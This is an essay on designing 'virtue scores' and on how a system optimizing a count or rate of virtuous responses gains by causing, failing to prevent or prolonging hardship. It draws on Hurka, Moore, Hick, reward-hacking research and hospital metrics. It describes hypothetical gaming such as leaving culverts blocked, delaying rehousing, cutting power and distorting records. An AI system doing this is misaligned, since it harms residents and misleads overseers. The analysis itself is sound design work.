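# Normalizing virtue scores by hardship the system did not cause

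## What a virtue score is and why counting rewards hardship

A virtue score is a number that expresses how well people behave when something goes wrong for them or for others. It may cover courage in a flood, compassion towards a sick neighbour, or resilience, which means staying mentally well through bad times or recovering quickly afterwards. Hardships and virtuous responses both go into the score. A hardship is an event that harms or threatens a person and to which someone could respond virtuously. A virtuous response is anything done in response to a hardship that earns credit in the score, such as pulling a stranger out of the water or coping well with the loss of a job.

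The difficulty begins when a system chooses its actions to raise the score. The system is usually an AI system, but sometimes an institution such as a welfare office. It can raise a plain count of virtuous responses by helping people respond better, or by letting more hardship reach them. One proposed repair normalizes the count by dividing the virtuous responses by the hardships people met, leaving out any hardship the system caused. How well this works depends partly on what can be observed when scoring.

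### Standing virtues and observed responses

The word "virtue" can refer to a lasting trait or a single act. Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, calls the first use global (she is a brave person) and the second local (that was a brave act). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) starts from the global use, defining a virtue as a deeply entrenched disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain characteristic ways. According to the entry, it would be reckless to credit someone with such a disposition after one act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing the person's reasons.

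Philosophers disagree about whether virtue belongs primarily to acts or to character. On one view, which Hurka traces to Aristotle, an act is virtuous only if it comes from a firm character. Hurka prefers the opposite view, which he finds in the twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross, that an act can be brave whatever the person is usually like. His best example is a committee deciding whether to award a medal to a soldier who threw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. No committee would withhold the medal because the act might have been out of character.

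A virtue score counts local events, so it can be computed without settling this dispute, but the meaning of a high score depends on the answer. For an Aristotelian, the count is at most weak evidence about character. For somebody who agrees with Hurka, each credited response is itself good, so a larger count looks like more of what matters. Whether that good could ever be worth the hardship is a separate question, which the next section takes up. Even on Hurka's view the count is imperfect, because the virtue of an act lies in its motive. A man who gives $20 to a homeless woman to impress his friends has not been generous, but an observer would probably credit him with generosity.

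There is also little evidence of courage, compassion or resilience until something goes wrong. Aristotle remarked in *Nicomachean Ethics* that the brave man needs power and the temperate man needs opportunity, since otherwise nobody could recognize either of them. The Roman philosopher Seneca built much of *On Providence* around the same thought. He wrote that we judge a pilot in a storm and a soldier in a battle, and that an athlete who enters the Olympic games with no opponent wins the crown but not a victory. Compassion depends on trouble even more directly. *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka, 2010) defines it as wanting another person's pain to end and being pained when it does not, so there is no occasion for compassion unless somebody is in pain.

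Resilience researchers have had to build this dependence into their measurements. Kalisch, Köber and colleagues (2021), in *The Frequent Stressor and Mental Health Monitoring-Paradigm*, point out that a record of people's mental health alone carries no information about their resilience, because resilience is mental health despite adversity. They imagine two students who develop the same moderate depressive symptoms in their first two years at university. Student A has moved to a distant and expensive city, made no friends, lost her boyfriend and failed important exams. Student B has lost her boyfriend but otherwise had an easy time. Student A is more resilient, because her symptoms are no worse despite her greater troubles. The same reasoning can undermine an apparent finding about resilience. One study reported that wealthier people had fewer mental health problems after the onset of a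 physical disability, and Kalisch and colleagues suggest that money may simply have protected them from the further troubles that usually follow, such as medical bills and lost income.

A bare count of virtuous responses has the same flaw, because in a year without hardship it is zero whether the residents are brave or cowardly.

### Reading a score and maximizing it

If a clerk tallies brave acts at the end of the year and files the total, the blind spot does little damage. The total will be high after a bad winter and low after a mild one, and a careless reader may draw the wrong conclusion, but the tally does not make the winter any worse. The blind spot matters more when a system chooses its actions by their effect on the total, because the total is then an objective and no longer just a measure.

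The general worry is called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the problem in AI, describes how this usually happens. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train a model on a proxy, a computable stand-in score. Early in training, a high proxy score goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, for which a high score no longer goes along with real quality.

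*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a score that is informative about a program's ordinary output but greatly reduces quality when a system maximizes it. A program answers a prompt in one of three ways. It gives the first answer 49% of the time, the second 49% and the third 2%, and the answers' true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score gives true quality a weight of 0.6 and an irrelevant feature a weight of 0.4. The answers rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on that feature, so their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The scores are informative about the program's ordinary output because the first answer scores higher than the second and is better, and the third rarely appears. A system that maximizes the score always gives the third answer, which lowers average quality from about 0.74 to 0.40.

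*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar effect in a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy of this kind. After training, the model's answers were longer and more noncommittal, with more citations and jargon. A diagnostic score meant to expose the problem was near 0.99 on the held-out test cases, even though almost all of the answers were wrong.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can rank the options for a given task perfectly well. Problems arise only when the score contains missing or mistaken information and an optimizer can exploit the gap, with or without bad intentions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a common finding of earlier research, that the gap between proxy and true quality widens as optimization pressure grows and comes from the proxy rather than the optimizer's motives. A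 count of virtuous responses omits where the hardship came from, and a system that runs public services has many ways to exploit that omission.

### The count score in an invented town

A fictional town, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, illustrates the incentive. One system runs the town's services, including flood defences, home care, housing repairs and benefit payments. In an ordinary year, 100 hardships occur. Fifty fall on group A, whose members respond virtuously 90% of the time, and fifty on group B, whose members do so 30% of the time. For now, every hardship counts equally, regardless of severity.

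| | Hardships a year | Share met virtuously | Virtuous responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Group B | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Whole town | 100 | 60% | 60 |

The count score, S, is the number of virtuous responses. If H stands for a group's hardships and q for the probability that one of its members meets a hardship virtuously, then

S = q_A × H_A + q_B × H_B = 0.9 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 60.

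One more hardship in a group raises the expected score by that group's q, which is 0.9 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Since q is never negative, an extra hardship never lowers the system's expected score, and it raises the score whenever there is some chance of a good response. If the town's hardships double and the two groups share them as before, the expected score becomes 90 + 30 = 120. Nobody has become more virtuous, since group A still responds well nine times in ten and group B three times in ten.

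Moral improvement cannot raise the score as much as doubling the hardship, which brings it to 120 without making anyone more virtuous. If the system ran remarkably successful courses that lifted group B from 30% to 50%, the score would rise by 10. Even if the whole town met every hardship virtuously, the score would reach only 100. Preventing hardship lowers the score. A new flood wall that spared each group ten hardships a year would lower it by 9 + 3 = 12 points.

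People who meet twice as much trouble may tire, and some will break, so response rates may fall. But at 200 hardships, the town's average rate would have to fall from 60% to 30% before doubling the hardship stopped raising the score. The system could therefore score higher while its residents became markedly less brave and less kind. Extra credit for difficult cases would strengthen the incentive to add hardship. There is some reason to give extra credit, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes it as particularly admirable when a very poor woman returns a full purse, or when somebody in deep grief helps a visitor. A score that followed this judgement would reward poverty and grief as well as good conduct.

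The closest precedent in the AI literature is a footnote in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995). It warns that an agent scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up may bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it quickly and score well. The owner wants a clean floor, but that is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. Similarly, Hurka concludes from the psychology of helping that if most people help in one situation but not in another that differs only trivially, anyone who wants more generous acts should place people in the first. This advice is harmless when it involves only small differences of setting, but the situations that bring out courage and compassion are ones in which somebody is in danger or in pain.

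### Causing hardship, failing to prevent it, prolonging it

The crudest way to raise the score is to cause hardship. In the town, the system might cancel home-care visits so that neighbours step in. Aristotle thought it obvious that nobody goes to war for the sake of being at war, and that a man who made enemies of his friends to bring about a battle would seem "absolutely murderous". A system that maximizes a count of brave acts has the same reason to start battles, because they give people occasions to be brave.

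People have also occasionally caused emergencies to be rewarded for responding to them. The Australian Institute of Criminology describes firefighters who lit a fire, reported it and attended with their unit, hoping to be seen as heroes, and a few who lit fires for overtime or because they were paid for each fire they attended. Such cases are rare. Police in New South Wales investigated some 1,500 suspicious fires between 2001 and 2004 and charged 50 people, 11 of whom were volunteer firefighters from a rural fire service with 69,000 members.

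A case from Sicily is closer to a count score, because the crew's pay depended on call-outs. According to the BBC's *Sicily fire crew 'caused fires for cash'* (2017), police accused 15 volunteers of starting fires, or having them reported, to collect about 10 euros an hour, and alleged that their commander skipped shifts to light them. A police official said in The Irish Times' *Sicily firefighters suspected of starting fires to get work* that the crew had attended 120 incidents, compared with another squad's 40. According to Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, the Italian state police investigated all 15 for fraud and some for arson as well. These were accusations, though Italian media reported that most of the crew had admitted the fraud. The Australian figures suggest that conscience, comradeship and fear of prison keep nearly all firefighters from lighting fires. A system that aims only to raise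 its count has none of these restraints unless somebody builds them in.

Failing to prevent hardship earns the system the same reward as causing it, and leaves less evidence. If the system learns that a culvert is blocked, does not send a crew, and the street floods, each flooded household in group A adds 0.9 to the expected score, as much as if the system had opened a sluice gate on purpose. A rule against causing harm might not cover this case, and the decision could look like thrift, since any public service leaves some repairs undone. Russell and Norvig's cleaning agent could similarly earn more by not putting down a doormat, so that there is more dirt to clean.

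The system can also raise the score by prolonging a hardship that has already begun, even just through slow paperwork. Suppose a family in group B is waiting for the system to rehouse it, and each month it has an independent 30% chance of responding in a way that the score credits. If the records count each month of waiting as a new hardship, the expected number of virtuous responses rises from 0.3 after one month to 1.8 after six. The incentive remains if the records count the whole wait as a single hardship and the score credits the family once it has responded well in any month. The chance of credit then rises from 30% after one month to 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%, after six.

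### The proposed repair

To fix this, the system's designers first divide the number of virtuous responses by the number of hardships encountered, so the doubled town scores 120/200, the same 0.6 as the original 60/100. They then count only exogenous hardship, meaning hardship whose occurrence does not depend on what the system does, so the system gets no credit for responding to a flood it caused.

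The system can still raise the repaired score in three ways without anybody responding better. It can steer hardships away from group B and towards group A, whose members already respond well. It can redefine events, so that a hardship that someone responded to badly no longer counts as a hardship, or an ordinary reaction counts as a virtuous one. Or it can distort the record of which hardships people went through.

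## The worth of a good response once the hardship exists

It helps to know what a virtue score should express before judging the repair. If courage and compassion were valuable enough, a town with floods and brave rescuers could be better than the same town without floods, and a system that let the water in would benefit the residents. One well-known argument in the philosophy of religion comes close to this view. Some value theorists accept that a good response to hardship is valuable but deny that it could ever make the hardship worth having.

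### Virtue earned against evil

The philosopher of religion John Hick proposed the "soul-making" theodicy, an explanation of why a good and all-powerful God would permit suffering. Hemmingsen (2019) sets it out in *Soul-making and social progress* in order to criticize it. Hick held that God made human beings morally immature and left them to grow through their own choices. He thought free will alone could not justify this, because a perfectly good being could be free to sin and never do so. His justification was that virtue earned by deciding rightly in the face of challenge and temptation is "intrinsically more valuable" than ready-made virtue. Earned virtue logically requires something to struggle against, so even an omnipotent God could not create it in a world without evil.

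Hick gave no argument for valuing hard-won virtue above the effortless kind. He called this a basic value judgement, which he could only present in the hope that others would find it compelling. Even if they do, it does not follow that the suffering is worth having. Someone may value hard-won courage more and still wish the war had never happened. Hick's theodicy also needs the assumption that earned virtue is valuable enough to outweigh the suffering that makes it possible. Justifying a system that created hardship for the sake of virtue would require the same assumption.

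Hemmingsen grants the comparison for the sake of argument and concludes that the theodicy commits Hick to opposing social progress beyond a certain point. This is clearest if progress means less suffering. Hick could reply that no society will remove all adversity, since people fall ill even with the best health care, and people who no longer worry about food or crime may quarrel more. But his view would still imply that a society able to nearly abolish crime and disease ought to hold back, so that its members have enough to struggle against.

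Progress could also mean more virtue, and Hemmingsen considers two ways a better society might produce it. One is to give people a better start. On a scale from 0 (complete immaturity) to 100 (moral perfection), they might begin life at 20. If the value of virtue depends on how far a person has come by her own efforts, this head start makes her eventual goodness less valuable, and Hick should oppose it. If the head start doesn't reduce that value, God could have started everyone at 99, with one step left to earn, and most of the world's suffering would be pointless.

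The other way is to help people grow faster from the same starting point. More struggle might do this until it overwhelmed them, so the ideal society would give each person exactly as much adversity as helped her grow. Hick argued against a world like that, because if people knew that all suffering was deserved or useful, nobody would try to relieve it, and they would lose one of their main opportunities for moral growth. Hemmingsen replies that the same would happen if people built that world themselves, so Hick has to oppose building it. Hick could answer that storms and diseases would still provide enough adversity in a perfectly just society, but that would imply that nobody should try to eliminate disease.

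Part of this argument concerns only God, who would have to explain why people did not start out in a better society. The part about human conduct applies directly to a virtue score. A system that accepted Hick's valuation would stop preventing hardship once what remained suited the residents' growth, so it would have a reason to leave some culverts blocked in the invented town. It might also see little value in the courses for group B, since a lesson is more like a head start than a struggle.

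Defenders of Hick can appeal to the way parents raise children. Hemmingsen quotes a summary of his view in which God is more like a parent than a pet owner, because a parent wants a child to have courage and unselfishness as well as pleasure, while a pet owner only wants the animal to be comfortable. The analogy works best for small difficulties, such as losing a game. It is much weaker for floods and serious illness, which can destroy people's capacity to grow, and a virtue score would count these hardships.

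### Moore on pity for real suffering

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) agrees with Hick that some virtues depend on evil. It makes no sense to pity somebody for their well-deserved happiness or to endure something beautiful. Courage and compassion therefore involve an awareness of something bad, but Moore did not think this made the bad thing worth having.

Moore's argument depends on a distinction between something's value "as a whole", which comes solely from how its parts combine, and its value "on the whole", which also includes the values of the parts themselves. His example is retributive punishment, which combines two evils, wickedness and pain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wickedness has a value of −10, the pain has a value of −6, and matching the penalty to the crime adds 11. The value as a whole is 11, and the value on the whole is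 −10 − 6 + 11 = −5, which is still bad but less bad than the wickedness alone.

Compassion works similarly. A neighbour's compassion for a woman in pain is good in itself, and Moore thought it better as a whole than compassion for a character in a play, because the neighbour knows that the suffering is real. But the value on the whole also includes the woman's pain. Moore saw no reason to think that this total is ever positive when the evil actually exists, and he denied that it is a good thing "that suffering should exist, in order that we may compassionate it". His ideal world contains imaginary evils but no actual ones, because the appreciation of tragedy is a great good and King Lear's sufferings hurt nobody. Testing courage with simulated hardship has the same appeal, since nobody is hurt.

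Moore did not claim to have proved this. He allowed that some evil might be a necessary part of the greatest possible good, and said only that we have no reason to think so in any actual case. Like Hick, he relied on the reader's judgement about examples. Hemmingsen's argument gives some reason to side with Moore, because Hick's judgement implies conclusions about disease and crime that few people would accept.

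Moore also insisted that a fitting response has real value once an evil exists. Suppose that a hardship has a value of −1 and a good response to it is worth 0.8. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| No hardship | 0 |
| A hardship that nobody meets well | −1 |
| A hardship that somebody meets well | −0.2 |

Once a hardship has happened, a good response improves matters by 0.8. But causing the hardship in order to get that response makes matters worse by 0.2 overall, even if the response is certain. The value of a good response is therefore conditional on the hardship, and there is a reason to respond well to whatever hardship occurs but no reason to cause any.

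Theories on which the good consists in getting what one wants face a similar problem. Hurka points out in *Value Theory* that if the good were the combination of having a desire and satisfying it, people should form intense desires that are certain to be satisfied, such as a desire for grass to be green. Most desire theorists avoid this by saying that the good is the desired thing itself, on the condition that somebody desires it. A count score makes the same mistake as the combination view, and the mistake is worse for hardships because, unlike a desire for green grass, they do harm.

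### Why the response is worth less than the hardship

In *Moore in the Middle* (2003), Hurka makes Moore's judgement about compassion part of a general theory by bringing together four principles scattered through Moore's chapter. Loving something good for its own sake is good, and so is hating something evil. Loving something evil is evil, and so is hating something good. The principles are recursive, meaning they also apply to their own results. If pleasure is good, being pleased by another person's pleasure is good, and so is being glad that somebody has this generous attitude.

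On this account, compassion is good because pain is bad. A compassionate neighbour would have prevented the pain if she could, even though her compassion would then have had no object. The strength of the attitude matters too. Hurka thinks an ideally virtuous person would be five times as pained by a pain five times as intense.

Hurka's comparative principle, in *Value Theory*, is that a virtuous attitude always has less value than the particular good or evil it is directed at. On this view, pain met with compassion cannot be better than no pain and no compassion, and a vicious impulse that somebody is ashamed of cannot be better than no impulse and no shame. Moore did not go this far, since he thought admiring something beautiful was better than the beauty itself.

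Other philosophers have valued virtue much more highly. According to *Moore in the Middle*, Moore's contemporary Hastings Rashdall thought that an attitude always has more value than its object, and W. D. Ross thought that virtue has infinite value compared with all other goods and evils. Hurka objects that if Ross were right, a virtuous person's life would be overwhelmingly good even in unremitting agony, and better than a life of ecstasy in which she was slightly less virtuous. This is a strong objection to Ross, but Rashdall could avoid it by giving virtue a high but finite value, so the case against him depends mostly on examples like pain and compassion.

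*Some Difficult Intuitions for the Principle of Universality* (2009), a paper on desert and intrinsic value, raises a doubt about the comparative principle by suggesting that a very intense wrong attitude might have a value larger in magnitude than that of its minor object. For example, wild gloating over a neighbour's stubbed toe may be worse than the stubbed toe. Because this example involves a vice, it does not show that a good response could outweigh a hardship. If a score deducted points for vicious responses, there would be even more reason to prevent stubbed toes.

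*Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends an Aristotelian view, against Hurka, that the value of virtue differs in kind from the goodness of states of affairs and is in some sense greater. That would be a reason not to add virtue and suffering in one sum. But if virtue has a different kind of value, more occasions for virtue need not make the world better, so the view would give no reason to maximize a count of virtuous responses.

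### The net score

A score based on Moore's and Hurka's views would subtract the badness of the hardships from the goodness of the responses. Let v be the value of one virtuous response and c the disvalue of one hardship, in the same units. With S virtuous responses and H hardships, as before, the net score is

N = vS − cH.

With v = 0.8 and c = 1, the town's score is 0.8 × 60 − 1 × 100 = −52. If group members respond virtuously with probability q, one more hardship changes the expected score by vq − c, so creating a hardship raises the expected score only if vq is greater than c. Since q is at most 1, this is impossible when v is less than c, however brave the residents are.

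| Change in the town | Effect on count score | Effect on net score |
|---|---|---|
| One more hardship in group A | +0.9 | −0.28 |
| One more hardship in group B | +0.3 | −0.76 |
| Twice as many hardships in both groups | +60 | −52 |
| A flood wall that spares each group ten hardships | −12 | +10.4 |
| Courses that raise group B's rate from 30% to 50% | +10 | +8 |

Preventing any hardship now raises the score, and so does helping people respond better. The highest possible score is zero, in a year without hardship. If all 100 hardships occurred and the residents responded virtuously to every one, the town would still score −20.

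These results depend on giving each hardship its full disvalue. For example, the family in group B that is waiting for the system to rehouse it has a 30% chance each month of a response that earns credit. If the whole wait counts as one hardship with a disvalue of 1, the expected net score rises from −0.76 after one month to about −0.29 after six, so the system still gains by delaying. If each month counts as a separate hardship with its own disvalue and its own possible response, the expected net score falls from −0.76 to −4.56 over the same period, so the system gains by rehousing the family quickly.

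Severity causes a similar problem. If every virtuous response is worth 0.8 but a minor hardship has a disvalue of only 0.5, causing a minor hardship in group A raises the expected score by 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. Hurka's idea that attitudes should be proportional to their objects suggests solving this by making the value of each response a fixed fraction, k, of the disvalue of the hardship it answers. One more hardship then changes the score by c(kq − 1), which is negative for any severity as long as k is less than 1.

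Even then, the system may raise its score by making an existing hardship worse. Suppose that a street has flooded and the residents have a 30% chance of responding virtuously. If the flood has a disvalue of 1 and a virtuous response is worth 0.8, the expected net score is 0.3 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.76. If the system then cuts off the power, the disvalue might rise to 1.2 and the chance of a virtuous response to 90%, because neighbours can see that they are needed. The expected net score would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.48.

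Someone who simply adds up values may accept this result. Moore thought that where one evil already exists, it can be worth creating a second if the two together are less bad than the first alone. But many people would object that the residents have a claim against the system that it not cut off their power. Hurka explains that some moral theories include a duty not to destroy what is good, which is separate from the duty to promote it and stronger. A net score does not account for such a duty, so the designers would have to add a rule against causing harm.

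### Ten compassionate onlookers

So far, each hardship has had at most one virtuous response. Now suppose a man is in pain, with a disvalue of 1, and ten onlookers each feel compassion worth 0.2. Each onlooker's compassion is worth much less than the pain is bad, as Hurka's principle requires. But if the values are additive, the compassion is worth 2 in total and the whole situation has a value of +1. Five onlookers would offset the pain, and with six, a system would gain by causing it. The system could also gain without causing any pain, by publicizing a hardship that had already happened, since each additional compassionate onlooker would add 0.2.

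Hurka's principle, as he states it in *Value Theory*, does not rule out that the compassion of many onlookers could together outweigh the pain they respond to. It compares each attitude with its own object and sets no limit on the combined value of many people's attitudes to the same object. Moore's claim is broader. It covers the total state of things, so it implies that no number of compassionate onlookers could make the pain worthwhile. But Moore offers no rule for combining the value of their compassion that would guarantee this.

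Hurka does point out that compassion is itself painful, which reduces the total. It is good as compassion and bad as pain, which is why people sometimes keep bad news from their friends. If each onlooker's distress has a disvalue of 0.15, the net value of each response is 0.05, and the situation with ten onlookers has a value of −0.5. This only raises the number of onlookers needed to outweigh the pain to 21.

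One could instead average the value of the onlookers' compassion. The average is 0.2 however many onlookers there are, so the situation has a value of −0.8. But an eleventh onlooker whose compassion was worth only 0.1 would then make the situation worse, even though he felt sorry for the man. Hurka similarly objects to averaging in general because adding a pain milder than the current average does not make things better.

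The values could also diminish, with each onlooker's compassion worth half as much as the last one's. The total would then stay below 0.4 however many onlookers there were. But the tenth person's compassion would be worth less than a thousandth of a unit, even if it were exactly like the first person's. *Some Difficult Intuitions for the Principle of Universality* makes a similar objection to diminishing values, because an earlier person would improve the world more than an identical later one.

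For a practical score, it may be enough to cap the total credit for each hardship below its disvalue, for example at 0.8. Designers can do this without claiming that the fifth onlooker's compassion is worthless. The drawback is that the system gets no credit for bringing in a fifth helper when a flooded street needs ten. It would still have a reason to bring in more helpers if they reduced the hardship's disvalue by ending it sooner.

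### Why someone might still prefer a rate

The net score requires numbers for v and c, which counting responses and hardships does not supply. Hurka notes that when two goods each have their own scale, the ratio between their values depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Somebody has to decide how much courage would balance a given amount of flooding. Philosophers of Moore's time thought that such comparisons could only be rough. According to *Moore in the Middle*, J. M. E. McTaggart doubted that one pleasure could ever be called exactly twice as great as another, though he was certain that he got more than twice as much pleasure from turtle soup as from pea soup. Rough judgements like his might establish that v is less than c, but the net score requires a figure for every kind of hardship.

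The disagreement also affects whether the system has a reason to create hardship. Creating a hardship raises the net score in any group whose response rate is above c/v. If the designers sided with Rashdall and set v at 1.2 and c at 1, the threshold would be about 83%, and each extra hardship in group A would raise the score by 0.08. If they sided with Ross, any hardship with some chance of a virtuous response would be worth creating, just as it was under the count score.

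Designers who agree with Moore could create the same incentive by mistake. For example, the correct values might be v = 0.8 and c = 1, but the designers might set c at 0.7 because residents understate how much they suffer. An extra hardship in group A would then raise the expected score by 0.02, even though it makes matters worse by 0.28.

A rate avoids these problems because it uses neither v nor c. Followers of Hick and Moore can agree that 70 virtuous responses to 100 hardships are better than 60, even if they disagree about whether the hardships were worth having. If hardship doubles and people respond as before, the rate does not rise, even if we misjudge the value of courage. But the rate also leaves out how bad the hardship is, so the flood wall that adds 10.4 to the net score keeps the rate unchanged at 0.6 (48/80).

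## Dividing by the number of hardships

The rate score divides the number of virtuous responses by the number of hardships people encountered:

R = S/H.

In an ordinary year, the town scores 60/100 = 0.6. The flood wall keeps the score at 0.6 because it prevents as many hardships in group A as in group B, so people respond to the remaining hardships just as well on average. Most policies affect the groups unevenly, and then the score can change even though nobody responds any better or worse.

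### When an extra hardship raises the rate

Suppose k more hardships occur, and people respond virtuously to each with probability q. The expected number of virtuous responses rises by kq, so the new rate is (S + kq)/(H + k). Subtracting the old rate gives

(S + kq)/(H + k) − S/H = k(q − R)/(H + k).

The denominator on the right is positive, so the change has the same sign as q − R. Extra hardship raises the rate exactly when q is greater than R, just as an exam result raises a student's average only if it is above that average.

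If the town's hardships double and the mix stays the same, q equals R, so the score stays at 0.6, as the designers intended.

But the system still gains by adding hardships that people handle easily. If fifty more hardships reach group A, whose members respond well 90% of the time, the rate rises to (60 + 45)/150 = 0.70. The courses that raise group B's response rate from 30% to 50% also bring the overall rate to 0.70, since the town then has 70 virtuous responses to 100 hardships. A system that optimizes only the overall rate has no reason to prefer the courses, and bursting fifty pipes may take fewer resources.

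Preventing k hardships changes the rate by k(R − q)/(H − k), so prevention raises the rate only when the people spared would have responded worse than average. Preventing twenty hardships in group B raises the rate to 54/80 = 0.675, while preventing twenty in group A lowers it to 42/80 = 0.525. The system therefore scores lower for sparing people who would have coped well, even though hardship is still bad for them.

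Whether preventing a person's hardship raises the system's score also depends on how well everyone else behaves. Suppose a few newcomers respond virtuously 65% of the time. Protecting them lowers the score while the town's rate is 60%, but raises it once the courses have brought that rate to 70%, even though the newcomers and their troubles haven't changed.

### The same effect in hospital statistics

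Hospitals already use rates of this kind, such as failure to rescue, which is the share of surgical patients with serious complications who die. A lower rate is better, but preventing a complication raises the rate if patients with that complication are less likely to die than the average patient counted.

Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, examined Swiss hospital records from 2019 to 2023. Of 41,506 surgical patients with at least one of five kinds of complication, 7,310 died in hospital, a failure-to-rescue rate of 17.6%. The death rate was 5.0% among patients in the blood-clot category (307 of 6,168) and 28.8% in the category for shock and cardiac arrest (3,739 of 12,972). If the hospitals had prevented every case in the blood-clot category, and those patients had developed no other complication, there would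 have been 307 fewer deaths, but the failure-to-rescue rate would have risen to 19.8% (7,003 of 35,338). Schwappach and colleagues adjust for the type of complication when they compare hospitals, which should remove much of this effect.

A hospital's failure-to-rescue rate is the share of its patients with complications who die. According to the review *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer*, including patients with any complication lowers this rate, compared with including only those whose complications required an intervention. A hospital could therefore look better at rescuing patients because more of them had complications that were unlikely to kill them.

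In one study of readmission rates, prevention did coincide with a worse-looking figure. DuBard, Jacobson Vann and Jackson (2015), in *Conflicting Readmission Rate Trends in a High-Risk Population*, studied North Carolina patients with multiple chronic or catastrophic conditions who were covered by Medicaid, a public programme mainly for people on low incomes. Between 2008 and 2012, while the state was trying to improve their care, hospital admissions fell from 579.4 to 518.5 per 1,000 people, and readmissions within 30 days fell from 123.3 to 110.7 per 1,000. But the share of discharges followed by a readmission rose from 18.3% to 18.7%. DuBard and colleagues suggest that the patients who still needed hospital care were more complex cases.

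The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Taking a different look at readmission metrics, penalties* (2014) reported that hospitals with poor readmission figures could lose up to 3% of their payments from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It raised the possibility that Medicare was penalizing some hospitals that had reduced both admissions and readmissions. The article paraphrased the geriatrician Joanne Lynn as saying that the problem was the denominator.

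Prevention doesn't always make a rate look worse, however. *Declining Admission Rates And Thirty-Day Readmission Rates Positively Associated* (Dharmarajan, Qin and colleagues, 2016) compared changes across communities of elderly Medicare patients from 2010 to 2013. The communities with the largest falls in admissions also had the largest falls in readmission rates, even though the patients who still went to hospital were sicker, and the pattern held after adjustment for patients' risk. This is consistent with the algebra, which assumes that people respond to the remaining hardships as before, because better care outside hospital could both prevent admissions and help discharged patients recover. Readmissions are an imperfect parallel, because each one is also an admission and so affects both the numerator and the denominator.

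### The price a rate puts on hardship

Designers can calculate the rate without deciding how bad a hardship is, but maximizing the rate still implies a weight for hardship. In the town as it stands, one more hardship raises the rate if q is above 0.6. It raises the net score if q is above c/v, where c is the disvalue of a hardship and v is the value of a virtuous response. So for small changes, the rate gives the same incentives as a net score in which a hardship is 0.6 times as bad as a virtuous response is good.

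A 1967 result by Werner Dinkelbach extends this to large changes. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates it: the choice that maximizes a ratio f/g also maximizes f − κg if κ is the best attainable ratio. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) gives a version for a series of decisions, in which a policy accumulates rewards and costs, and notes that the maximum of the difference is zero. Suppose the town's system has only the four options below. The best attainable rate is 0.7, so the system acts as if each hardship cancelled 0.7 of a virtuous response.

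| Option | S | H | Rate | S − 0.7H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the town as it is | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | −10 |
| Add fifty hardships in group A | 105 | 150 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Prevent twenty hardships in group B | 54 | 80 | 0.675 | −2 |
| Prevent twenty hardships in group A | 42 | 80 | 0.525 | −14 |

This penalty per hardship doesn't depend on how much people suffer. It rises when residents respond better, even though their bravery doesn't make a flood more damaging. If each hardship earns credit at most once, the best attainable rate is at most 1, so the penalty can't exceed one virtuous response per hardship. But if Hurka is right that a good response is worth less than the hardship it answers, the penalty should always be above 1. With the values in the earlier examples, v = 0.8 and c = 1, it should be 1.25.

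### One hardship or a million

The rate does not depend on the number of hardships. A single hardship met well scores 1/1 = 1, and so do a million hardships met equally well.

Dividing a measure of how people respond by the number of hardships keeps a town from looking more compassionate because it is larger or had a worse winter. Schwappach and colleagues give a similar reason for measuring failure to rescue. Researchers think the risk of dying from a complication depends less on the mix of patients than the risk of developing one does, and reveals more about how well a hospital recognizes and treats patients who are deteriorating.

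The rate is inadequate as the sole objective of a system that can affect the amount of hardship. If complications of every type had doubled in the Swiss hospitals and patients had died at the same rates, there would have been 14,620 deaths instead of 7,310, but the failure-to-rescue rate would still have been 17.6%. Similarly, the rate gives the town's system no reason to prefer ten hardships to a thousand if the mix is the same. This is better than preferring the thousand, as the system would under a count score, but any other consideration can then decide the matter, so if the system also has to keep within a budget, it will not build the flood wall.

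A simple precaution is to report both parts of the fraction. *A quick note about Brock, et al. (JAMA, 2013)* (The Incidental Economist, 2013) includes a passage from an evaluation of efforts to reduce rehospitalization, in which the evaluators advise future projects to consider tracking the numerator and denominator separately. They had found that hospitalizations and rehospitalizations fell at the same average rate, so the percentage alone would have hidden the improvement. Reporting "60 of 100" would let the town's council see whether hardship was rising, but the system would still have no incentive to prevent it unless the council also gave it a target for H.

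### A year without hardship

If the system prevents every hardship, the rate is 0/0, which has no value. Statisticians can usually set such cases aside. *The Counterfactual Combine* (Susmann and D'Alessandro, 2026) takes methods for comparing health-care providers and adapts them to American football kickers and baseball batters. It defines success rates only for kinds of attempt that have some chance of occurring. A kicker who never kicks has no success rate and doesn't need one. But a system choosing between plans has to compare a year without hardships with the alternatives, so it needs a value for that year.

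If the designers leave the score undefined, the program may discard any plan without a score. It will then never choose a plan that is certain to prevent all hardship, and will keep at least one hardship in every year. The designers could instead assign a score to peaceful years. The table shows how one hardship in an otherwise peaceful year would change the expected score under three such conventions.

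| Score for a year without hardship | One hardship in group A | One hardship in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.6, the average of earlier years | +0.3 | −0.3 |

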